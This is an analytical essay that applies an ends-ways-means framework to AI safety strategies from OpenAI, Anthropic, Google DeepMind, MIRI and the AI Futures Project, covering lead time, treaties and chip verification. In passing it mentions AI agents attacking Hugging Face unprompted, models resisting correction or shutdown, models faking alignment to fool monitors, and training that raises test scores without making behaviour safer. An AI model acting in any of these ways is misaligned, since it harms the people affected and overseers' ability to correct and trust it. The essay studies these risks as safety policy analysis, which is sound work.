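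### What is an acceptable risk of extinction?

For an ordinary project, a risk is acceptable if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss. Wylie turned this into algebra in 1953, after an Army witness had answered difficult budget questions in Congress by calling things "a calculated risk". In Holcomb's version, a strategy is worth trying if

P × S > C × (1 − S)

where P is the gain from success, S is the probability of success and C is the cost of a failed attempt. Wylie was joking, and he warned that nobody should ever put numbers into his formulas. But Holcomb found a 1998 CIA study that, in all seriousness, multiplied the loss by its probability in the same way.

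If failure means extinction, and extinction is a thousand times as bad as success is good, a strategy needs a better than 99.9% chance of success to be acceptable. If extinction is infinitely bad, no strategy with any chance of causing it is acceptable.

Doing nothing might also end in extinction, although the inequality seems to favor it. The inequality leaves out a term that Wylie defined for the loss from not making the attempt. People in AI safety often disagree about this term. A developer who thinks that others will build dangerous systems anyway expects a large loss from standing aside, while a campaigner who thinks governments could stop everyone expects a small one.

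It is better to compare strategies with each other and with inaction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 10% without a plan and 6% with it, including any harm the plan does. The plan is better than inaction, but 6% isn't acceptable if another plan could achieve 2%. The people who want to carry out a plan usually supply the estimates, and nobody can check those estimates against past extinctions.

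The Joint Chiefs tell strategists to keep reassessing a strategy and to correct it as the situation changes. This is the usual remedy for a bad estimate, but it works only if the strategists survive the failure. A plan that could cause extinction therefore has to specify beforehand which warning signs would make the organisation stop.

It also matters who accepts the risk. Holcomb says that a "moderate" risk might satisfy a Senate committee but look dangerous to the command that has to fight. In Lykke's scheme, officers assess the risk and report it to civilian leaders, who in a democracy answer to voters. A company's board can accept a risk to its shareholders' money, but nobody has authorised it to accept a risk of death for everyone else. A national legislature has a better claim to accept that risk, though only on behalf of its own citizens.

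Getting everyone's consent would be impossible, and requiring it would block plans that reduce the danger as well as plans that increase it. Nobody consented to the existing danger either. Campaign groups also impose risks on people who had no say. For example, a ban on advanced AI could delay a medical treatment, although a ban, unlike extinction, is reversible.

A reasonable minimum is for the organisation to publish its estimate of the risk, including the risk from its own plan, and to let someone who doesn't profit from the plan decide whether it goes ahead. Most private organisations can't meet the second condition without a government's help. Until an organisation meets it, a reader filling in the acceptability test should record that the organisation has accepted the risk on other people's behalf.

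## What does the framework find in the safety strategies of AI companies?

A frontier developer owns models, computing power and laboratories, which should make its safety plan more feasible than a campaign group's, but the company's safety researchers don't control these resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted from July 2023 to May 2024, reportedly ran short of computing power even though the company had plenty.

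### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the team in the post *Introducing Superalignment*, with the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the work. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it with a lot of computing power to do most of the remaining research. They would first have to train AI on tasks too hard for humans to grade and search the resulting model for hidden faults. They would also train some misaligned models on purpose to see whether their tests caught them. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

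Few AI safety plans are as specific as the announcement, which gave an end with a deadline, a way to reach it, and a figure for the scarcest of the means.

The team did get some results. In December 2023 it published an experiment that imitated humans supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The team trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With an adjusted training method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was far better than the model that supervised it but worse than GPT-4 could do when trained on correct answers.

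In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than eleven months into its planned four years. The company said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that the team never got close to 20%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

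In the framework's terms, this was a resource gap, and the size of the pledge made the gap easy to overlook. The pledge was also ambiguous, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 is a fixed amount. If the company's capacity had doubled every year, that amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and about 1% after four. A reader in 2023 who checked who controlled each resource would have noticed that the team depended on executives who also needed the processors for products. That check is easier to think of in hindsight, and a reader who made it in 2023 still could not have learned from it what the executives would do.

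The announcement also had a mechanism gap, because OpenAI planned to share its results widely but didn't explain why other developers would adopt an alignment method that might be expensive or slow. The team closed before anyone could find out whether automated alignment research works, so the team's failure is not evidence against the approach, which other companies still depend on.

### What Anthropic says it is trying to do

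Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains its strategy mainly through essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The most recent, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November 2026, sets out what he calls a theory of change. Its final end is for the world to get the benefits of AI while the risk becomes very small across the whole industry, not only at Anthropic.

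The oldest of the ways is what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic would show that a careful company can succeed, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity would push others to copy it. For example, when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Publishing research is also part of this way. In 2023, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* already described a steady stream of safety research meant to be useful to the whole field.

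This mechanism is real, but the evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own experience, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Competition for staff can probably lead a company to publish more safety research, but is less likely to make it delay a model worth billions of dollars. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may name a practice to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would give the other company a false impression of what attracts people.

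In autumn 2026, Amodei added another way, which he calls pacing. He gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps: putting independent evaluators to work inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

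Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. In November it added an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed a pretraining run (the long first stage of training a model) by six weeks.

| End | Stated ways | Means, and who controls them | Missing or doubtful |
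|---|---|---|---|
| Other developers adopt safer practices | Publish research; let recruits, customers and the press reward careful companies | Reputation, staff and a place near the frontier (Anthropic) | Why rivals would copy practices that cost them a lot |
| Outsiders can check what developers do | Embedded evaluators; compulsory audits | Access to Anthropic (Anthropic); authority over other companies (governments) | A law covering everyone |
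| Safety work keeps up with capabilities | Waiting periods; limits on the pace of development | Anthropic's lead (Anthropic, for as long as it lasts); legislation (governments) | Whether these would provide enough time |
| Anthropic's models are aligned and hard to misuse | Alignment training, safeguards, and research into what happens inside models | Researchers, computing power and models (Anthropic) | Amounts; whether the training works in new situations |
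| Authoritarian states do not build powerful AI first | Export controls; safety talks with China | Diplomatic and legal authority (the US government) | How to verify what China does |

Amodei writes that Anthropic has always spent "a substantial fraction" of its efforts on AI risks. OpenAI's 20% was at least a number.

Several of the ways need legal authority that Anthropic can only ask for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to the slow-speaking Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. Anthropic released a policy framework with the essay, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it called for binding audits of frontier models. The pacing proposals are less developed. In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs wrote that they were so new that the company was still working out whether they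 could become policy language, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Amodei called his November version an early outline.

An older document, Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024), goes into more detail about the last stage. It is a personal view, not a company commitment, but it draws on many discussions inside Anthropic, where Bowman led a safety research group. He divides the future into three chapters. In the first, Anthropic prepares, and staying close to the frontier is "perhaps our top priority", subject to strict safety conditions. In the second, which depends on the same idea as Superalignment, AI systems about as capable as human researchers do much of the remaining safety work. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman, and a company that hasn't already solved the main problems probably can't recover from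 a serious mistake.

Bowman expected Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to restrain the company. In the version he describes, Anthropic would pause training or deployment if it could not show that its safeguards were good enough for the risk. *TIME* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its central pledge to hold back training in such cases. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't specify what evidence would persuade him.

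As for acceptability, Anthropic publishes redacted risk reports, so outsiders can examine some of its reasoning. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs and releases, which would give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from it. No such law exists yet, so Anthropic still decides how much risk everyone else should bear, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

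### From a commercial lead to a safe outcome

Amodei admits that the race to the top works better if Anthropic is the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead, since in his view Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top. Whether the lead is worth having therefore depends on what else Anthropic could do with it.

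In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, infers a plan from the company's behaviour (CA23, 2026). In this account, Anthropic races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses and uses its lead for alignment research. It then lets AI improve itself further and gambles on a "pivotal act", a single action drastic enough to end the danger from everyone else's AI.

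CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed but first offers six points in its defence:

- Lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and this is one of very few plans that go all the way there.
- If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the plan might be the best available.
- People today are not very moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power.
- Anthropic's models are clearly less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's.
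- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The last two are arguments for the race to the top, and they would hold even if Anthropic never used its lead for anything. The point about gathering power supports the plan only for someone who trusts Anthropic more than they trust everyone else, and it is hard to expect that trust from the people who would lose power.

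Amodei rejects this kind of reading. The day after CA23's post, though without mentioning it, he wrote that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. An inferred plan is also weaker evidence than a published one. But some of the company's defenders outside it describe much the same thing, and it is worth testing because it at least explains what a lead would be for. It needs five things to happen:

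1. Anthropic is ahead when AI becomes dangerous.
2. It recognises this and stops.
3. Its rivals take long enough to catch up.
4. It uses the time to produce an aligned system.
5. That system prevents a catastrophe caused by someone else's.

The resource gap in the third step is a lack of time. CA23 argues that Anthropic will probably end up with a lead of less than a month. In September, Amodei said that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but that is at least twelve times as long as the lead CA23 expects. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks even a year or two is too little (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Lifland used the project's model to estimate how much delay each of the November proposals would cause.

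| Source of time | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own lead | Under 1 month (CA23) |
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones (Lifland) |
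| What Amodei hopes to gain from slowing down | 1 to 2 years (Amodei) |
| What would make the risk very small | Many years (Lifland) |

Lifland's delays are the middle values of very wide ranges. For the longer waiting period, he generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Even so, the voluntary measures provide only weeks of delay, and Amodei hopes for years. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei calls the waiting period a first small step, and Lifland sees some value in practising the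 technique.

Each day that Anthropic voluntarily waits also shortens its lead by a day, unless other companies wait too. Two 14-day delays could use up a lead of under a month.

The second step, stopping, depends on the company's willingness to lose money. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue, or substantial parts of its lead, for its mission. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that, by one group's estimate, the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Both could be true, since a company can make real sacrifices and still speed up, especially when AI does more of its research.

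Racing for a lead also uses up time that everyone could have spent on safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's efforts bring dangerous AI forward by six months and give it a two-month lead to use for safety research at the end. This helps only if a month of research at the end is worth more than three months of earlier research. With a one-month lead, it would have to be worth more than six. Late research may be worth more, because researchers could study nearly superintelligent AI and get help from it. Amodei makes a similar point about the 2023 calls for a pause, comparing alignment work at that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But the case for leading depends heavily on how much more late research is worth, which nobody has measured.

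The fifth step has the clearest mechanism gap. If Anthropic finishes an aligned superintelligence a week before its rivals finish theirs, the rivals' systems may still be unaligned. Amodei comes closest to an answer in his essays, where he writes that well-made AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that someone builds carelessly or uses maliciously. That might be enough if defence is easier than attack. If it isn't, Anthropic would have to stop its rivals by force or sabotage, or persuade a government to do so, and a pivotal act would be one company using power over everyone else. Bowman wrote in 2024 that Anthropic lacked the "expertise or the authority or the legitimacy" to deal alone with AI's effects on society as a whole, such as changes in the labour market, and a pivotal act would need far more of all three.

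A lead might help even without a pivotal act. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that safety measures such as closer monitoring and delays cost money, and that only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. His argument covers only the leading companies' own models, so it doesn't address the fifth step.

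### Should a safety-minded company stop on its own?

If the lead is short and the last step has no mechanism, a company that fears catastrophe might do better to stop. The blogger Scott Alexander argues against stopping in *Against SURA* (31 October 2026), which compares two kinds of plan. Plan A, which he prefers, is a global pause. Under Plan C, the fallback if nobody can arrange one, the companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company allows, and spend that time on alignment research. They then release a system they hope is aligned, just before the others overtake them.

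Alexander uses the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the view that companies, their employees and even countries must stop now, whatever their rivals do. He objects that this would ruin Plan C without making Plan A much more likely. The most careful companies would drop out, leaving the least careful to carry on.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as cruder calls to beat China. In both, a group that considers itself good races to build something dangerous before the bad people do. He cites Alexander's own praise for "asymmetric weapons", such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Buterin argues that racing works equally well for anyone, and that every company in the race can tell itself that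 it is the responsible one.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply on X. Alexander agreed that bargaining should come first, but denied that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace answered with other comparisons. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises its own militia to overthrow the government first and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens' militia or arrest it.

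The analogies differ mainly in how dangerous the better side is. Ukraine's army would not destroy the world if Ukraine won, but a misaligned superintelligence built by a careful company might. Alexander's comparisons fit if a careful company's AI is much less likely than a rival's to cause a catastrophe, and Pace's fit if the two are about equally dangerous. That is a factual question about alignment, which can't be settled by analogy.

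SURA, as Alexander defines it, also has a mechanism gap, because it has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks this makes it a straw man. His *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a better version, in which a company stops its capabilities research and invites others to follow. The company moves the researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and it resumes training if nobody joins in. Irving adds that getting companies to promise to pause if others do may be no easier. Such a promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are thinking, which companies seldom do.

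In Irving's pause, the company loses at most the part of its lead that it uses while waiting for a response. If CA23 is right and Anthropic's lead will be under a month, Anthropic has little lead to lose, so a trial pause would sacrifice less than Alexander's argument suggests. However, a very short pause might not persuade anyone, and a long one could leave Anthropic well behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts Alexander's strongest point, that many of the futures in which people survive may depend on Plan C. He thinks reasonable calls to stop would probably still help on balance, even with Plan C.

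Alexander could answer the point about the short lead by counting the joint lead of several careful companies, which might be longer than Anthropic's own. But the companies would have to agree to slow down together to use it.

### Antitrust law

Competition law makes such an agreement risky. Competing companies generally may not agree to limit what they produce, and a promise to develop AI more slowly looks a lot like that kind of agreement. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favourably to his essay, according to Karpf.

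On 18 September 2026, within days of the essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Nobody has proved this, and publicly supporting an idea falls short of making an agreement. The suit still makes it riskier for a company to say "we will slow down if you do", because plaintiffs who win an American antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

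Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. They may have meant different kinds of cooperation, since sharing alignment research carries much less legal risk than agreeing to limit the pace of AI development. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

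In ends-ways-means terms, a joint slowdown has a resource gap because the companies lack a necessary means, legal permission to coordinate. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period avoids this problem because a company is free to slow down by itself. A legal limit would also avoid it, because each company would be obeying the government rather than acting on an agreement with its competitors. The legally safest options are therefore a unilateral delay, which reduces the company's lead, and legislation, which the companies can't pass.

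### Would the extra time produce aligned AI?

All these plans assume that researchers would know what to do with the time. The fourth step in the chain, using that time to build an aligned system, is feasible only if alignment training generalises, meaning that good behaviour learned in training carries over to different situations. A superintelligent system would meet many situations that nobody had been able to test.

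Anthropic's own research gives mixed evidence. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older Claude models. When they trained one to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a set of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. This is encouraging because giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why) and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

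In the same study, training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits. A company with three weeks of lead left would be tempted to train on whatever its tests measure, and could then resume development with a model that had excellent scores but was no safer. An automated researcher rewarded for better scores might make the same mistake much faster.

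Seven months later Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. His *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalize much better than others. But Lindsey's assessment comes from inside the company whose plan depends on how well this training generalizes, at a time when Amodei was writing that the right choices could make the risks very small.

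So the fourth step is not yet feasible with current methods, and more computing power alone would not change that. The missing means is knowledge, which makes it hard to estimate how long the step would take. Researchers might gain that knowledge in a year or two, and the progress in May gives some reason for hope. A month is enough to apply a method that already works, but probably not to discover one and check that it holds up in unfamiliar situations.

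### Google DeepMind's technical approach

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published a more detailed technical plan than the one in Anthropic's essays, but it covers less of the problem. In the plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set themselves the end of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) without incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. They define AGI as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

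Google DeepMind's plan focuses on two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. To prevent it, the company would test each model for dangerous abilities and, if it found any, restrict access, monitor use and protect the model from theft. Misalignment is when the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, and the plan has two defences against it. Researchers first try to train a model that behaves well, using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. They also treat the finished model like an employee who might be a spy, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

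The second line of defence makes the plan less dependent on how well alignment training generalises, because monitoring might still catch a failure in an unfamiliar situation. But both defences could fail together, since a model clever enough to fake good behaviour in training might also fool the monitors. Shah and colleagues propose looking for such weaknesses before release with stress tests and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

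They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and then speed up its own development, leaving people very little time to notice problems and react. They therefore prefer methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training, and they expect AI to take over more of the safety work if progress accelerates. They also assume that capabilities will not make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them. This assumption is very important to the plan because gradual progress lets researchers find their mistakes on weaker systems first.

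On means, the summary of the approach gives no budget, staff numbers or share of computing power, and it doesn't say who could delay a product if the safety work fell behind. A research agenda would not normally include these details, so their absence is weak evidence about what Google spends, but Superalignment showed why they matter. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that puts the misuse plan into practice, provides a little more information. A September 2025 revision extended it to models that might resist their operators' attempts to correct them or shut them down, and required safety reviews before some large-scale uses inside the company as well as before public releases.

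Shah and colleagues point out the largest gaps themselves. They leave new risks from superintelligence to future work, although they see nothing that would stop AI from passing human level. They also exclude structural risks, which are harms that arise from interactions among many people, companies and AI systems and that no single developer could have prevented. They exclude these because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily create.

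That limit is fair for a technical paper, but it excludes the race between developers. Even if Google carried out the whole approach perfectly, a competitor could still release a dangerous system, or Google could come under pressure to cut its own tests short. Shah and colleagues call technical work only half of the picture and want wider agreement on standards to prevent a race to the bottom. They hope the paper will help build that agreement, but they state no other way of contributing to it.

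## What does the framework find in plans that depend on governments?

Google DeepMind leaves the problem of the race between developers to norms and institutions that don't exist yet. Creating those institutions is the whole strategy of some organisations outside the AI companies. They have very little of what this requires, so they have to persuade governments, above all those of the US and China.

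The plans that depend on governments conflict with each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants countries to agree to halt frontier AI development. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies instead on rival powers threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. The AI Futures Project proposes a deal between the United States and China that would slow AI development for about a decade without stopping it.

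### An internationally agreed halt

MIRI, a research nonprofit founded in 2000, began with technical research on AI safety and turned towards policy and communications in 2023. Its technical governance team set out a plan in the May 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The team notes that the paper gives the team's own views, not those of MIRI as a whole.

The final end is to avoid catastrophe, especially human extinction, which the team considers the likely result of building superintelligence soon. The plan has two intermediate ends. The first is for countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery to stop dangerous AI work on demand. The second is for them to later use it to impose a worldwide Halt until researchers have good reason to think they can safely resume, which the team says could take decades.

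Separating the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it makes the plan easier for governments to accept, because they can want the ability before they have made the decision. The team also argues that the Off Switch would help against terrorism and international instability, so an official who doubts that AI will escape human control still has a reason to build one.

MIRI has since drafted the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training, track AI chips and ban some research. MIRI admits that nobody will implement it immediately, and includes a version that countries could adopt in stages.

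The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another draft treaty with more detail on enforcement. Under Article V, countries would gather their AI chips at declared sites, where inspectors could monitor them or confirm they were switched off. If a country persistently broke the treaty, the others might destroy its chips. Article IX would place international auditors inside high-risk organisations, including some that used to do AI research.

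| Step | Stated way | Means, and who controls them |
|---|---|---|
| The public and officials accept the danger | Research and public communication | Staff, money and reputation (MIRI) |
| Countries reach an agreement | Draft treaties, one of them in stages | Drafts (MIRI); power to make treaties (states) |
| Countries can check on each other | Declared chip sites, auditors and intelligence | Research on methods (MIRI and others); access, inspectors and spies (states) |
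| Countries enforce the agreement | Destroying a persistent violator's chips | Force (states) |
| AI becomes safe enough to resume | Cautious research during the Halt | Researchers and funding (mostly other people) |

Everything depends on the first step, which the team treats as unsolved. Its list of research questions includes how to create a common understanding of the risks and get different actors to support an Off Switch. The paper describes a Halt that countries would impose "if and when there is sufficient political will", and political will is the kind of intangible resource that Yarger distrusts.

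The team is also short of people. It lists about 400 research questions and expects to make progress on only a small subset, so it invites others to work on the rest.

MIRI's publications give conflicting advice about what a government should do first. The May 2025 paper recommends building the ability to stop. A note in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, advises against smaller steps that only keep that option open, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. The two documents represent the views of different people, which may explain the difference, but an official who read both would not know which advice to follow.

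Verification is the most developed part of the plan. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, focuses on computing power because frontier AI depends on it and inspectors can track hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for countries to check each other's claims. Proposed methods include security features on chips, taps on network cables, sensors that record power use, interviews with staff and ordinary spying.

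Better verification might also help with persuasion. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, points out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether each side can tell if the other is complying. A president who fears AI but fears Chinese cheating more might sign once inspectors have reliable tools.

Few people are working on those tools. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a workshop of about 40 people as the first of its kind. He calls the field "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding" and says that China has essentially no community working on verification for AI treaties. The shortage of talent and funding is a resource gap that donors could close. The lack of a Chinese community is harder for them to fix, and it matters because Chinese officials are unlikely to trust monitoring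 devices that only Americans and Europeans have examined.

The link from the Halt to the final end is also incomplete. MIRI's team lists "not a complete strategy" among the Halt's drawbacks. A Halt prevents extinction by AI while it lasts, but someone still has to work out how to build superintelligence safely, or countries have to keep the Halt going indefinitely.

### A slower route to superintelligence

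The AI Futures Project doubts that a halt would last long enough. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the project's announcement, *AI 2040*, the story is a recommendation, not a prediction, and took most of the team's time for a year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the plan in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded on 27 and 28 July 2026. It has four principles:

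- **Buy time.** Countries ban "intelligence explosions", in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, though not the models themselves.
- **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so nobody has a monopoly.
- **Make progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, countries destroy the data centres built since it began.

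| Phase | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | The US tracks chips, requires more openness from companies and pays for verification research | American political support; government staff who understand AI |
| 2029 | The US and China make a deal and pause AI development for about six months | Both governments' consent; a record of where the chips are; monitoring equipment |
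| Early 2030s | Companies build better models under a ceiling that both countries raise together | Regulators who recognise danger; a way to destroy new data centres |
| Mid- to late 2030s | Development pauses at about the level of top human experts, and AI systems work on alignment | Controls that can contain those systems; a deal that survives changes of government |
| About 2040 | Superintelligence | A solution to alignment |

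The scarcest resource early on is time. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, so a serious effort starting at the end of 2026 would have it ready between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. But Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. He says the deal could start without the technology, but at a much higher cost.

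Money is less of a problem. According to the interview's summary, the initial monitoring hardware would cost under $10 billion, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. That is far beyond any campaign group's budget but small for the two governments or the companies.

The project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Alexander. The plan assumes that China or the United States hides the remaining chips and trains a dangerous AI with them. By the project's figures, the secret effort would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. This is one reason the plan aims to finish by about 2040.

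If the estimate is wrong, a secret project might succeed in two years. Kokotajlo argues that the open projects, with vastly more computing power, could then succeed in a few months, so the world would be in even more danger without a deal. That is a good argument for urgency, but it doesn't make the deal work, because neither country can rely on counting chips if a small number of them is enough.

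The two governments also have to want a deal. Kokotajlo argues to Americans that a race could end in a rogue AI, a world war or a dictatorship at home, and that any one of these is reason enough to slow down. He expects China's motive to be that it is losing the race. He concedes that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously now and believe that time is on their side. As long as they think so, he doesn't expect them to want a deal.

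*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, questions whether the American and Chinese governments will change their minds about a deal. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, from batteries to robots. Kokotajlo responded that if China did catch up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more. That may be true, but a deal requires both countries to want it at the same time.

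He has since come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. One rule he suggests would make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He estimates that about half goes to research and training today, and that the rule would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Because Chinese developers copy a lot from American ones, he expects the rule to slow them too. The rule would bind all American developers, unlike a single company's decision to stop.

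This is a better plan in the framework's terms, because its first step needs the consent of only one government.

### How long can an agreement last?

MIRI and the AI Futures Project agree about the danger and about many of the methods for monitoring chips. They disagree mainly about how long countries can keep their commitments.

Alexander cites arms agreements that did not last. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran held for barely two years. He also expects better chips and algorithms to make dangerous AI easier to build in secret. On this view, a halt that produces no solution within a decade or two only postpones the race.

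MIRI's team thinks the research could take decades. If so, the AI Futures Project's schedule works only if AI systems do most of the research. OpenAI's Superalignment team made the same bet. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years. He thinks huge numbers of fast, trustworthy AI researchers plausibly could, but people would first have to make them trustworthy.

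Neither side claims to be certain. In a comment on the announcement, one of the people behind Plan A wrote that a full shutdown "might even be better". Kokotajlo said that evidence of stable deals lasting decades would move him towards supporting a shutdown.

They also treat research differently. MIRI's draft agreement would ban some of it, while Plan A calls for publishing nearly all of it. A commenter on the announcement argued that open publication could spread an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which would make controls on data centres useless. The reply was that restricting what researchers say would make it harder for the public to judge risks. Both points are sound, and the choice between restricting and publishing research depends on how likely such an algorithm is.

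### What happens if the deal collapses?

Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, which creates a danger that a halt would avoid. If the United States is one year from superintelligence when it signs in 2029, it might be only one month away by 2033 because it will have many more chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes this growing stock of computing power as fuel for a much faster intelligence explosion.

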